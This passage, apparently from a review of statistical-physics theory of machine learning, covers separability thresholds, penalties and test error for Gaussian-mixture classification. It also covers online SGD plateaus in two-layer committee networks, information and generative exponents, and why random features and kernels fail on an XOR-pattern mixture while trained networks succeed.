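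This threshold matters to statisticians who use logistic regression without a penalty. On a separable training set, doubling a separating weight vector lowers the logistic loss of every example, so the loss has no minimum at any finite vector and the maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, pointed out that knowing this geometric condition does not help an analyst predict from the data distribution alone whether the estimate will exist. Thomas Cover had answered that question in 1965 for labels that are pure noise, and Candès and Sur studied it for labels that depend on the inputs. For two clusters with centres ±v and a common covariance Σ, *Large scale analysis of generalization error in learning using margin based classification* (2020) gives a threshold that depends on v and Σ only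 through 4vᵀΣ⁻¹v. This number is enough because a linear change of coordinates makes the clusters round without affecting whether a flat boundary separates them.

### Clusters that are not round

Unlike separability, the test error depends on the shape of the clusters. With a common covariance C, Mai and Liao give the error of a weight vector ŵ as Φ(−ŵ·v/√(ŵᵀCŵ)). The best direction is then C⁻¹v, which relies most on the coordinates with little noise. Even with unlimited data, averaging gives the direction v, so it is no longer optimal. For example, if the centre v has only two nonzero coordinates, both equal to 1, and the noise variance is 1 in the first and 1/4 in the second, the error is 3.7% for the direction v and 1.3% for C⁻¹v.

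Mai and Liao found that the trained weights are distributed like (λ + θC)⁻¹ applied to the sum of a multiple of v and Gaussian noise, where θ is a positive number that depends on the loss. With a small λ, the weights point in the right direction on average but are very noisy. A large λ reduces the noise but turns the weights towards v. The best λ balances the two effects. *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen, 2025) studies two clusters of this kind at finite n and d.

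A finite penalty can also be best when both clusters are round and equal in size but have different widths. Loureiro, Sicuro and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models*, calculated the error of ridge regression for noise variances of 0.1 and 0.01 and found that the optimal λ was finite and depended on α. Examples from the wider cluster are noisier, so an ideal average would give them less weight. Ridge regression with a finite λ does this, whereas an infinite penalty weights all examples equally. However, no linear student is close to optimal here. An input's squared length divided by d tends to 0.1 in one cluster and 0.01 in the other, so a student that measured lengths would make no mistakes in the limit.

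Loureiro and colleagues also studied when it helps to look for a few relevant coordinates. In their example, the centres are nonzero in only 10% of the coordinates, and the noise variance is Δ₁ = 0.1 in those coordinates and Δ₂ in the rest. They compared ridge regression with the lasso, which uses the square loss and an ℓ1 penalty, and tuned λ for each. Once there were enough examples, the lasso was much better when the irrelevant coordinates were at least as noisy as the relevant ones. When the irrelevant coordinates were quieter, the two methods performed about equally. Ridge regression gives every coordinate some weight, which does little harm if the irrelevant ones contribute little noise. Where the lasso had lower test error than ridge regression, it had higher training loss. With few examples and irrelevant coordinates ten times as noisy as the relevant ones, the best ℓ1 penalty was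 vanishingly small.

### More than two clusters

These examples are special cases of a theorem by Loureiro and colleagues for K clusters with arbitrary centres, sizes and covariances. The student has one weight vector and one bias per cluster and predicts the cluster with the largest sum. The overlaps are now a vector m_k with K entries and a K × K matrix Q_k for each cluster k, since the student's sums can fluctuate differently in clusters of different shapes. To get the test error, one picks a cluster k, draws K sums from a Gaussian with mean m_k + b and covariance Q_k, and calculates how often the k-th sum is not the largest. The theorem covers a wide class of convex losses and penalties, assuming that the equations for the overlaps have exactly one solution. Its proof uses message passing because methods based on Gaussian comparison did not extend to several weight vectors and several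 covariances at once.

For the cross-entropy loss, the threshold at which a finite solution appears rises with K, because at fixed α each cluster has n/K examples, and falls as the noise increases. Loureiro and colleagues solved the equations for two to five clusters of equal size, with random centres of length about 1 and noise variance 1/2 in every cluster. In each case the training error was zero up to the threshold and positive beyond it, and with λ = 0.0001 the test error had a kink there. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions, averaged over 100 runs, agreed closely with these results. For K = 2, half the distance between the centres equals the noise standard deviation, as it does for ‖v‖ = 1 above, so the threshold is again about 3.7.

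With three equal clusters of the same round shape, the error again approached the Bayes-optimal value as λ went to infinity. When Loureiro and colleagues instead used covariances estimated from images, the best λ was finite, as expected for clusters that are not round.

### The variational bounds of 2026

Camilli, Contucci and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data*, return to two equal round clusters and prove a result about the whole Gibbs measure, not only its large-β limit. They apply adaptive interpolation outside the Bayes-optimal setting by using convexity to show that the overlaps do not fluctuate. The result covers smooth convex losses, including the logistic loss and a smoothed hinge, and penalties that add a convex function of each weight to the usual ℓ2 term.

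The theorem bounds log Z per weight from below and from above. Both bounds optimise the same function of six numbers: the overlap of a copy of the student with itself (Q), with another copy and with the centre, and three conjugate variables, one of which is r. (This r has nothing to do with the cosine in the formula for α*.) The function is concave in two of the six numbers and convex in two others, so the order of those four optimisations doesn't matter. The bounds differ only in the treatment of Q and r:

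- the lower bound is a maximum over Q of a minimum over r;
- the upper bound is a minimum over r of a maximum over Q.

If the two orders give the same value, the limit of log Z per weight exists and equals that value. Setting the derivatives of the function to zero then gives the saddle-point equations. Camilli and colleagues could not prove in general that the orders agree. Their formula for the test error requires agreement both for the loss itself and for slightly altered versions of it. For the ℓ2 penalty and large β, the proof by Mignacco and colleagues already determines the test error. For other penalties, the new theorem requires a condition on two variables, which one can inspect on a plot, instead of assuming that a system of equations has a unique solution.

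Camilli and colleagues inspected the function for the logistic loss, with an ℓ2 penalty and with a smooth version of the ℓ1 penalty. They evaluated it on a 50 × 50 grid of values of Q and r, optimising over the other four numbers at each point. Every surface was saddle-shaped, as it should be if the orders agree. For the ℓ2 penalty they chose α = 1 and α = 3 to cover both sides of the separability threshold, which they put at α = 2, its value when the clusters coincide. But their plots use ‖v‖ = 1, for which the threshold is about 3.7, so both choices lie on the separable side and the ℓ2 plots do not test the non-separable side.

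## A two-layer student taught by a two-layer teacher

So far every student has trained a single layer of weights, nearly always on a convex loss, so the result did not depend on the path training took. Training the hidden neurons as well makes the loss non-convex, so one has to follow the weights over time. This is easiest for online stochastic gradient descent, which uses each example for only one step. Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze introduced this approach for two-layer networks in 1995. In the same year, *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* by Saad and Solla applied it to any number of hidden neurons.

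### The equations for the overlaps

The teacher has M hidden neurons with weight vectors w*₁, …, w*_M, and the student has K with weight vectors w₁, …, w_K. Each network simply adds up the outputs of its hidden neurons, an arrangement known as a soft committee machine:

- teacher: y = Σᵣ g(uᵣ), with uᵣ = w*ᵣ·x/√d
- student: Σᵢ g(vᵢ), with vᵢ = wᵢ·x/√d.

The activation is g(z) = erf(z/√2). Since the outputs are real numbers, the test error is now half the mean squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs on a fresh input.

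One gradient step with learning rate η changes the student's weights to

wᵢ + (η/√d) δᵢ x, with δᵢ = g′(vᵢ)·[Σᵣ g(uᵣ) − Σₖ g(vₖ)].

The overlaps are now matrices: mᵢᵣ = wᵢ·w*ᵣ/d between student and teacher neurons, and qᵢₖ = wᵢ·wₖ/d between student neurons. Taking the inner product of the update with w*ᵣ/d shows that mᵢᵣ changes by (η/d)δᵢuᵣ. Multiplying out the product of two updated student vectors gives the change in qᵢₖ,

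(η/d)(δᵢvₖ + δₖvᵢ) + (η²/d)δᵢδₖ·‖x‖²/d.

The η² term is as large as the others because the squared length of an input is close to d. It describes how steps in directions unrelated to the teacher randomly lengthen the weight vectors.

A single step changes the overlaps only by about 1/d. Over many steps the average changes add up, while the random deviations largely cancel. If α, the number of examples used so far divided by d, serves as time, the overlaps follow

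- dmᵢᵣ/dα = η E[δᵢuᵣ]
- dqᵢₖ/dα = η E[δᵢvₖ + δₖvᵢ] + η² E[δᵢδₖ].

These equations are closed, meaning that the right-hand sides depend on nothing but the overlaps. This is because every training input is fresh, so the sums uᵣ and vᵢ are jointly Gaussian, just as they are on a test input. For the erf activation, Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, give every average as an explicit formula. With one neuron in each network and ρ = 1, the first equation becomes

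dm/dα = 2η/(π(1 + q)) · [(1 + q − m²)/√(2(1 + q) − m²) − m/√(1 + 2q)].

The right-hand side is positive at m = 0 and zero at m = q = 1, where student and teacher agree. A student with a single neuron therefore starts to learn immediately. A student with several neurons trains much more slowly.

### The plateau and specialisation

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three neurons in each network, with η = 0.1 and orthogonal teacher vectors of length √d. They started the student's self-overlaps qᵢᵢ between 0 and 0.5 and all other overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹². The error is then about 0.7. It drops quickly at first, as all nine overlaps mᵢᵣ grow together, and then stays almost constant for a long time. For small η, the values on this plateau are

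mᵢᵣ = 1/√(K(2K − 1)) and qᵢₖ = 1/(2K − 1) for all i, k and r,

or 0.258 and 0.2 for K = 3. All three student neurons have the same weight vector, which points along the sum of the teacher's vectors.

The error on the plateau is 0.0203. The best linear function of the input has an error of (1 − 3/π)/2 ≈ 0.0225, so the student has learned little more than the linear part of the teacher. It can improve further only if its neurons become different from one another. But identical neurons receive identical gradients, so only the small differences left over from the random initialization can separate them.

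Saad and Solla calculated how these differences grow. Each student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron rises and its overlaps with the others fall, and the deviation grows by a factor of e whenever α increases by

(π/2ηK)·(2K − 1)^(1/2)·(2K + 1)^(3/2),

which is close to 2πK/η for large K. In the run with K = 3 and η = 0.1 this is about 217 examples per input dimension. To grow from 10⁻¹² to a visible size takes about 25 such periods, or some 5,500 examples per dimension. Then the neurons specialise: each student neuron aligns with a different teacher neuron, and the error falls exponentially to zero.

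A higher learning rate shortens the plateau but raises its error, because the η² term keeps part of each weight vector outside the space spanned by the teacher's vectors. Above a maximum of roughly π√3/K, or 1.8 for three neurons, the student can't converge to the perfect solution. A student with fewer neurons than the teacher passes through similar stages but ends with an error proportional to the number of missing neurons.

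### The proof and its limit

In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that the equations become exact as d grows. Up to any fixed time α = T, the expected distance between the actual overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most C(T)/√d, where C(T) doesn't depend on d. The proof requires Gaussian inputs, a fixed number of neurons, and an activation whose value and first two derivatives are bounded, which includes erf but not ReLU. In a test with d = 784 and four teacher neurons, single training runs followed the predicted curves closely.

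The theorem also assumes that the initial overlaps are fixed numbers. If the student's weights start at random, its overlaps with the teacher are of order 1/√d, so they vanish in the limit. The differences between neurons then need about ½ log d periods of growth to become visible. This is only 3.5 periods for d = 1,000, but it exceeds any fixed T as d goes to infinity. In the limiting equations, a student that starts with zero overlaps never leaves the plateau. One has to keep track of d to find out how many examples a random start requires.

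### Students larger than the teacher

Goldt and colleagues also used the equations to study students with more neurons than the teacher. If the labels are noiseless, such students can still reach zero error. With label noise of variance σ² and only the first layer trained, the final error for small η is

(ησ²/2π)·(K − M + M/√3).

With two teacher neurons, a student with five neurons thus ends with 3.6 times the error of a student with two. The extra neurons have no teacher neurons to align with, so they only fit noise. Goldt and colleagues found the same growth with K in linear and ReLU networks, and also when they replaced the Gaussian inputs with images of handwritten digits. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, did not help in any of their experiments. A lower learning rate reduces the error but requires more examples.

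If the student also trains its output weights, the result reverses for sigmoidal networks, whose activation is a smooth step such as erf. With one teacher neuron of output weight v*, the final error for small η is ησ²v*²/(2√3πK), so a larger student does better. Several student neurons align with the same teacher neuron, and their output weights add up to its own, so the student averages several noisy estimates of each teacher neuron. In one run with M = 2 and K = 5, two student neurons aligned with one teacher neuron and three with the other. In linear and ReLU networks, which don't specialise in this way, the error stayed constant as K grew.

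All these cases use stochastic gradient descent, so the algorithm alone cannot explain why large networks generalise well. It also does not always find the best available solution. Large students sometimes got stuck for a long time with their neurons unevenly distributed among the teacher's. Extra neurons can also delay specialisation. *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) found that in soft committee machines the length of the plateau is proportional to K, while its height does not depend on K.

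### The information exponent

How long a student takes to get away from a random start depends strongly on the teacher's activation. The effect is clearest with one neuron in each network. Let the label be y = f(z), where z = w*·x/√d is a standard Gaussian variable, and let the student use the same f with weights of fixed length, so that m is the normalised overlap. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, write the expected square loss as

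constant − 2 Σⱼ cⱼ² mʲ, with cⱼ = E[f(z)hⱼ(z)].

Here hⱼ is the j-th Hermite polynomial. Apart from constant factors, the first few are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z, and any two of them are uncorrelated for Gaussian z. The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero. Near m = 0 the slope of the loss is proportional to m^(k−1), so

dm/dα ≈ constant × η m^(k−1).

At a random start, the overlap m is about 1/√d. If k = 1, m grows at a constant rate from the beginning, and the number of examples needed is proportional to d. If k = 2, m grows at a rate proportional to its own size, so the growth is exponential and learning takes about d log d examples. Specialisation in a committee follows the same law as the k = 2 case, because the differences between its neurons also grow in proportion to their size.

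For k ≥ 3 the initial slope is so small that noise becomes a problem. Solving the equation for m shows that ηα must reach about d^((k−2)/2). Meanwhile, the random parts of the steps add up to about η√(α/d). This sum must not exceed the initial overlap of 1/√d, so η²α can be at most about 1. Together, these conditions require a small learning rate and α ≈ d^(k−2), or d^(k−1) examples in total. Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this number is correct up to logarithmic factors.

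An easy target is f(z) = z³. It is correlated with z, since E[z·z³] = 3, so k = 1. Subtracting 3z removes this correlation. The resulting target, z³ − 3z, has k = 3 and requires about d² examples, although the two functions look similar for large z. In simulations with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues trained students on z³ − 3z from a random start with 30,000 examples per dimension, and m stayed near 0 for nearly all of the training. When training started at m = 0.5 instead, 500 examples per dimension were enough. The difficulty is therefore in finding the teacher's direction at all. Once the overlap is appreciable, the number of further examples needed is proportional to d for every target.

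### Transforming the labels

The information exponent describes how one algorithm performs, not how hard the problem itself is. For y = z³ − 3z, the average of zy is zero, but the average of zy³ is 324, so a student that cubes the labels before training faces a target with exponent 1. Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*, define the generative exponent k* as the smallest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. They give an efficient algorithm that finds the teacher with about d^(k*/2) examples, or about d if k* is 1 or 2. They also show that no algorithm in two broad classes, statistical-query and low-degree polynomial methods, can succeed with fewer, although the result for low-degree polynomial methods relies on a conjecture.

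The table lists the number of examples up to constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target f(z) | Information exponent | Online training | Generative exponent | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d | 1 | d |
| z² | 2 | d | 2 | d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² | 1 | d |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | d³ | 2 | d |
| z²e^(−z²) | 4 | d³ | 4 | d² |

Every polynomial has a generative exponent of at most 2. The last target is harder because almost every label is compatible with two values of |z|, one below 1 and one above, whose contributions to the average of z² − 1 cancel exactly. This cancellation happens at each label separately, so no transformation of the labels can undo it. An exhaustive search would still need only a number of examples proportional to d, far fewer than these algorithms need. Some algorithms outside the two classes, based on lattice reduction, do better on certain noiseless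 targets with a periodic structure.

### Using the same examples again

Ordinary gradient descent can transform the labels implicitly if it reuses examples. In the first step, each training example adds a label-dependent multiple of itself to the student's weights. Because x·x/d is close to 1, this shifts the student's sum v on that example by an amount that depends on y. The gradient in the second step contains a nonlinear function of the shifted sum, and therefore higher powers of y. For z³ − 3z, the y³ term points towards the teacher. Fresh examples produce no such shift because they played no part in earlier steps.

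Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on one batch of size proportional to d are enough for a student to gain a finite overlap with such targets. In their simulations with d = 5,000 and batches of 3d examples, a student that reused its batch learned part of z³ − 3z in two steps, while one that drew a new batch for each step learned nothing. Reuse did not help with z⁴ − 6z² + 3 in the same number of steps. This target is symmetric, so no function of y is correlated with z, and no fixed number of steps is enough as d grows. The paper places the specialisation of a committee in the same category.

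Reusing training examples makes the theory harder, because the sums on reused examples are not Gaussian and the equations for the overlaps no longer close. Dynamical mean-field theory, which physicists developed for disordered magnets, replaces these equations with a description of one typical weight and one typical training example. Each follows a random process, in which the rest of the system appears as Gaussian noise correlated over time and as a delayed response to the process's own past. The unknowns are now the noise correlations and the response, which are functions of two times instead of a few numbers, and one has to choose them so that they agree with the processes they produce.

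Fan and Wang (2026), in *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models*, proved that such a description holds for stochastic gradient descent with n proportional to d and batches much smaller than n. Training picks each example at random moments, a few times per pass through the data, and the typical example's sum jumps each time it is picked. When n/d becomes large, the theory with an ℓ2 penalty reduces to the equations of Saad and Solla. When the learning rate becomes small, it reduces to gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Between these extremes, Fan and Wang found in simulations that stochastic gradient descent can reach different minima from gradient flow, with different test errors, as the theory predicts. Their analysis near the start of training also confirms that the generative exponent, not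 the information exponent, determines what repeated passes can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. They leave the behaviour at long times open. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) treats a related process in which continuous noise replaces the random choice of examples.

### The best possible error of a committee

The slow part of online training has a counterpart in the Bayes-optimal error. In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) studied classification by majority vote, where the label is the sign of Σᵣ sign(uᵣ). The formula for the optimal error is the same as for the perceptron, except that q and r are now K × K matrices. They proved the formula by adaptive interpolation, under one technical assumption.

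Up to a critical α, even the optimal student's estimates of the teacher's neurons are all the same. Beyond this specialisation threshold, each estimate correlates with one particular teacher neuron. Online learning escapes the corresponding plateau by using more fresh examples, but below the threshold the examples do not contain enough information for any method to distinguish the neurons. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* describes such transitions in fully trained students as counterparts of the online plateaus, since both come from the freedom to exchange hidden neurons.

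When K is large and the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights, the optimal error eventually falls as 1.25K/α. Message passing does not specialise in this regime, and its error stays above a fixed positive value however large α/K becomes. The hard region therefore has no upper limit in α/K, unlike that of the perceptron with ±1 weights. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) traces large statistical-to-computational gaps in committee specialisation to the same mechanism that makes noisy one-neuron targets hard even when their generative exponent is only 2.

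### Narrow networks with general activations

The majority vote uses sign functions inside the network, which practitioners don't do. *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (Nwemadji, Pérez Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) uses the replica method to analyze a wide range of activations and losses. It assumes that K is large but much smaller than d, and measures the amount of data by the number of examples per weight, n/(dK). The student and teacher have the same number of neurons, and the student knows the teacher's output weights.

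The saddle-point equations can have three kinds of solution. In the permutation-symmetric solution, every student neuron is equally correlated with every teacher neuron, as on the plateau. In the specialised solution, each student neuron aligns with one teacher neuron. In the memorisation solution, which has no equivalent in online training, the student neurons take on distinct roles that help to fit the training labels, but none aligns with a particular teacher neuron, so the test error remains high.

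For noiseless regression, the Bayes-optimal error drops to zero at one example per weight. Nwemadji and colleagues compared this with ordinary gradient descent from random weights, for K = 10, d = 500 and a small ℓ2 penalty. With few examples, gradient descent ended with the same error as the memorisation solution. It reached the specialised solution only with at least about 2.3 examples per weight for ReLU and 2.5 for erf. For this network's 5,000 weights, that is roughly 11,500 and 12,500 examples, when 5,000 would in principle be enough. Noisy training that started close to the teacher's weights stayed in the specialised solution with fewer examples, which shows that the solution exists at those sample sizes even though training from random weights doesn't find it.

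Too strong a penalty also delays specialisation, and in the limit of an infinite penalty it never happens. The task also affects when specialisation happens. For noiseless classification with ReLU or erf neurons, the specialised solution already dominates at any positive number of examples per weight, and the transition happens earlier, when n is proportional to d.

The theory assumes a large number of hidden neurons, K, but it matched simulations with only ten. The replica-symmetric assumption is weaker, because it is unproven for this non-convex problem. The delay of gradient descent may come from atypical solutions that a replica-symmetric calculation does not include.

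### What fresh examples and few neurons leave out

Online training needs a lot of data. In Saad and Solla's run, the student needed about 72 examples per weight for the differences between its neurons to grow by a factor of e, whereas a student trained by gradient descent on a fixed training set specialised fully with about 2.5 examples per weight. The comparison is rough, because K differs and a higher learning rate would shorten the plateau, but it agrees with the results on reusing batches.

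The online equations also cannot describe overfitting. Each example is new to the student, so its expected error on that example is the test error, and no separate training error can fall to zero first. This rules out both memorisation and an interpolation peak. It also affects the conclusions about network size. For large but finite training sets, Goldt and colleagues found much the same behaviour as online. As they made the training set smaller, the lowest error moved to students with more neurons than the teacher, even though they trained only the first layer. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025) applies dynamical mean-field theory to training on a fixed dataset and finds that learning the target and fitting the noise can take place on separate timescales.

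Keeping K fixed while d grows keeps the overlap matrices small enough to solve for, and the method also works for clustered inputs if we include the overlaps with the cluster centres. But a teacher with a few neurons depends on only a few directions of the input. With M = 4 and d = 784, almost every direction is irrelevant to the label. If the width grows in proportion to d, the number of overlaps grows like d², and we need a different way to summarise them. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) develops one for online training.

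## Four clusters in an exclusive-or pattern

A linear student can reach the Bayes-optimal error on two round clusters of equal size, but it may do no better than guessing on four clusters in an exclusive-or pattern. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (Refinetti, Goldt and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixture of this kind to compare a small trained network with a random-features model, whose hidden layer stays fixed.

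### The mixture and its lowest error

The four centres are μ, −μ, ν and −ν, where μ and ν are perpendicular and both have length s. Points from the clusters at ±μ are labelled +1, points from those at ±ν are labelled −1, and all four clusters are equally likely. As before, the noise has variance one in every coordinate, so s is the signal-to-noise ratio, which stays fixed as d grows.

Two coordinates matter, one along μ + ν and one along μ − ν. They have the same sign at the centres ±μ and opposite signs at ±ν, so the label depends on whether the signs differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) operation.

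Someone who knows the centres assigns each point to the nearest one, which amounts to reading off the two signs. Each centre lies at a distance s/√2 from zero along both coordinates, so noise flips a given sign with probability p = ½(1 − erf(s/2)). One flipped sign changes the label. If both signs flip, the point lands near the opposite centre, which has the same label. The error is therefore 2p(1 − p), or

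½(1 − erf(s/2)²).

This error rate is about 36% for s = 1, 14% for s = 2 and 0.5% for s = 4. When the clusters have equal size and shape, no other rule has a lower error rate.

No flat boundary separates the two classes. If the clusters are far apart, a flat boundary can separate one from the other three, with an error of 25%, but training with a convex loss doesn't find such a boundary. The contributions of μ and −μ to the average of yx cancel, and so do those of ν and −ν, so the label is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input. The best linear fit under the square loss is therefore zero. By symmetry, the best linear fit under the logistic loss is also zero.

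Four ReLU neurons are enough to represent the best rule. Two of them have weights along μ and −μ, and their outputs add up to |μ·x|. The other two have weights along ν and −ν, and their outputs add up to |ν·x|. The difference |μ·x| − |ν·x| is positive exactly when the nearest centre has the label +1.

### Overlaps with the centres

To find out whether training reaches this solution, Refinetti and colleagues took the equations that describe online learning from a teacher's labels and extended them to clustered inputs. They train both layers of a student network f(x) = Σₖ aₖ g(vₖ), where vₖ = wₖ·x/√d, on the square loss.

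With a teacher, all the weighted sums had mean zero. In a mixture they are jointly Gaussian only within one cluster, where their means are not zero. On a point from the cluster at μ, they have

- means mₖ = wₖ·μ/√d, the overlaps of the neurons with the centre;
- covariances qₖₗ = wₖ·wₗ/d, the overlaps of the neurons with one another.

For the cluster at −μ, the means change sign. For the clusters at ±ν, the overlaps with ν, nₖ = wₖ·ν/√d, replace mₖ. The test error is the average of the errors on the four clusters, so it depends only on these overlaps and the output weights.

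With δₖ = aₖ g′(vₖ)(y − f(x)), the equation for qₖₗ is the same as with a teacher. The overlaps with the centres and the output weights follow

- dmₖ/dα = η E[δₖ μ·x], and the same for nₖ with ν·x;
- daₖ/dα = η E[g(vₖ)(y − f(x))].

Here μ·x and ν·x replace the teacher's sums. The label is constant within each cluster rather than a function of these two quantities. E averages over the clusters, and the equations still form a closed system.

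A network with four neurons has 22 unknowns: eight overlaps with the centres, ten among the neurons and four output weights. To find the error after long training, Refinetti and colleagues used the symmetry of the mixture to reduce the problem to two angles and two lengths.

### Training four neurons

At every plotted value of s, the resulting error for four ReLU neurons is close to the error achievable when the centres are known. Since α stays finite as d grows, the number of examples needed is proportional to d, although the constant can be large. In a run with eight neurons and d = 1,000, the weight vectors were best aligned with the centres after about 300 examples per dimension. They then turned away slightly, because the weights that minimise the square loss differ somewhat from those that minimise the classification error. Weight decay only increased the mean squared error.

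These calculations assume that the overlaps are already non-negligible at the start of training. Because the label is uncorrelated with every linear function of the input, a random start multiplies the number of examples needed by about log d, as it does for a target with information exponent 2.

Two theorems cover the random start for related problems. Glasgow (2023), in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studied inputs with independent ±1 coordinates, labelled by minus the product of two of them, and proved that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on both layers learns this rule from d times a power of log d examples. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, proved a similar result for a single round Gaussian cloud with the label −sign(x₁x₂). Many inputs then lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, where even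 a good network makes mistakes. The neurons gather into four groups of nearly equal total strength, one for each diagonal direction in the plane of x₁ and x₂. The bound on the loss falls only like 1/√(log log d), so it is too weak to be informative in realistic dimensions. But the theorem also implies that, as d grows, the network almost always correctly classifies points at least a fixed distance from the boundary.

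### More neurons than necessary

Although four neurons can represent the best rule, training often fails to find it. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, proved that equations of this kind hold for the logistic loss with an ℓ2 penalty, and solved them for very small noise. If the penalty is weak enough, four neurons with random initial weights converge to the best classifier with probability 3/32, or about 9%.

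This number comes from a simple count. A neuron with a positive output weight moves towards μ or −μ, depending on which side it starts on, and one with a negative output weight moves towards ν or −ν. Each neuron therefore falls into one of four groups at random. Once it points towards μ, a ReLU neuron is inactive on the cluster at −μ and learns nothing from it. Every group must therefore contain at least one neuron from the start. For K neurons, the probability of this is

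1 − 4(3/4)ᴷ + 6(1/2)ᴷ − 4(1/4)ᴷ,

which rises to 78% for K = 10 and 99% for K = 20. Ben Arous and colleagues checked the case K = 4 with 500 runs in 500 dimensions, and the fraction of successful runs matched 3/32.

Refinetti and colleagues saw the same trend with more noise (s ≈ 3.2). More of their runs succeeded as K increased, but the error of the successful runs did not fall. Extra neurons can't reduce the remaining error, because it comes from the overlap between the clusters.

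In *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery*, Sarao Mannelli, Ivashynka and colleagues (2024) found that a better order of examples can partly replace extra neurons. They began training with easier examples, whose centres lay up to three times as far out, and moved the centres to their normal positions over the first tenth of training. At intermediate noise levels, networks with four neurons then covered more of the clusters than when they saw the same examples in random order. With little noise, the ordering slightly reduced coverage, because it made neurons settle early on whichever centre was closest. With a lot of noise, performance stayed near chance within the training time in either order. The benefit of ordering disappeared when the network had enough neurons.

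### Why random features and kernels stay at chance

A random-features student also has a hidden layer, which can have far more than four neurons, but this doesn't help. Each neuron computes a feature σ(fⱼ·x/√d), where the fixed vector fⱼ has length about √d.

On the cluster at μ, the number inside σ is Gaussian with variance one and mean t = fⱼ·μ/√d. The random vector fⱼ is almost perpendicular to μ, so t is only about s/√d. The average of the feature over this cluster is therefore

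κ0 + κ1t + ½κ2t² + …,

where κ0 and κ1 are the constants from the Gaussian substitute and κ2 is the average second derivative of σ. The constant κ0 is the same for all clusters. The linear term has opposite signs at μ and −μ, which share a label, so it cancels in the class average. Only the quadratic term distinguishes the classes, and its size is about s²/d. For ReLU features with d = 1,000 and s = 2, the class averages of a single feature differ by roughly 0.001, whereas the feature itself fluctuates by about 0.6.

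Many weak features can add up to a strong one. If their fluctuations are roughly independent, the squared signal-to-noise ratio of the best combination grows like p(s²/d)², where p is the number of features, so it becomes appreciable only when p reaches about d²/s⁴. Refinetti and colleagues found the same scaling when they calculated the errors for unlimited examples. The errors for different d, p and s fall on one curve when plotted against √d/(s·p^(1/4)). With d = 10,000 and p = 20,000, performance improves from guessing to good around s = 8, although the best possible error is already only 0.5% at s = 4.

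Kernel regression corresponds to p → ∞, but then the number of examples n limits the student instead. The fitted function is a weighted sum of n terms h(x·xᵢ/d), one for each training example xᵢ, so the student in effect has n features. For two different examples, x·xᵢ/d is only about 1/√d in size, and h is nearly linear over such a small range. With n proportional to d, the student can use little more than this linear part, which contains no information about the label.

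Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, proved that the smaller of n and p determines what a random-features student learns. Their theorem covers a class of problems that includes inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere or over all vectors of ±1 coordinates. If the smaller number is much larger than d but much smaller than d², ridge regression learns only the linear part of the target, and no other kernel method does better. Refinetti and colleagues did not attempt a full proof for the mixture, but their simulations agreed with the calculation. With s fixed and p = 2d, the error of random features approached 50% as d increased, while the error of a trained ten-neuron network stayed near the optimum.

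### How far the gap extends

With more than about d² examples, a kernel can learn quadratic functions, which are enough for this mixture. The trained network's advantage is large when d is large and s is not. At d = 1,000 and s = 2, the estimate d²/s⁴ is 62,500 examples, or about 62 per dimension. The constants are unknown, so the advantage may be modest at such sizes.

The problem can be solved without a neural network. The average of y·xxᵀ over the distribution is ½(μμᵀ − ννᵀ), whose only eigenvectors with non-zero eigenvalues point along μ and ν. Its estimate from n examples has noise eigenvalues of order √(d/n), so both directions can be recovered when n is a sufficiently large multiple of d. Random features and kernels, by contrast, cannot adapt their features to the data.

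The disadvantage of a fixed kernel also depends on the inputs. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) considers labels that depend only on a subspace of d₀ directions, along which the inputs have r times the standard deviation of the other directions. Kernel regression then behaves as if the dimension were the larger of d₀ and d/r². For d = 10,000, r = 10 and d₀ below 100, this effective dimension is 100, and a quadratic target requires on the order of 10,000 examples, compared with 100 million when r = 1. In the mixture with fixed s, the total variance along each of μ and ν is 1 + s²/2, which does not grow with d, so a kernel gains no such advantage.

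Ghorbani and colleagues tested this explanation on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. On the original images, a trained two-layer network and several kernel methods had similar accuracy. They then added noise to the fine detail of both training and test images, which made the inputs vary more equally in all directions. All the methods lost accuracy, but the kernel methods lost much more than the network did. The theory is therefore consistent with a kernel matching a network on some image datasets.

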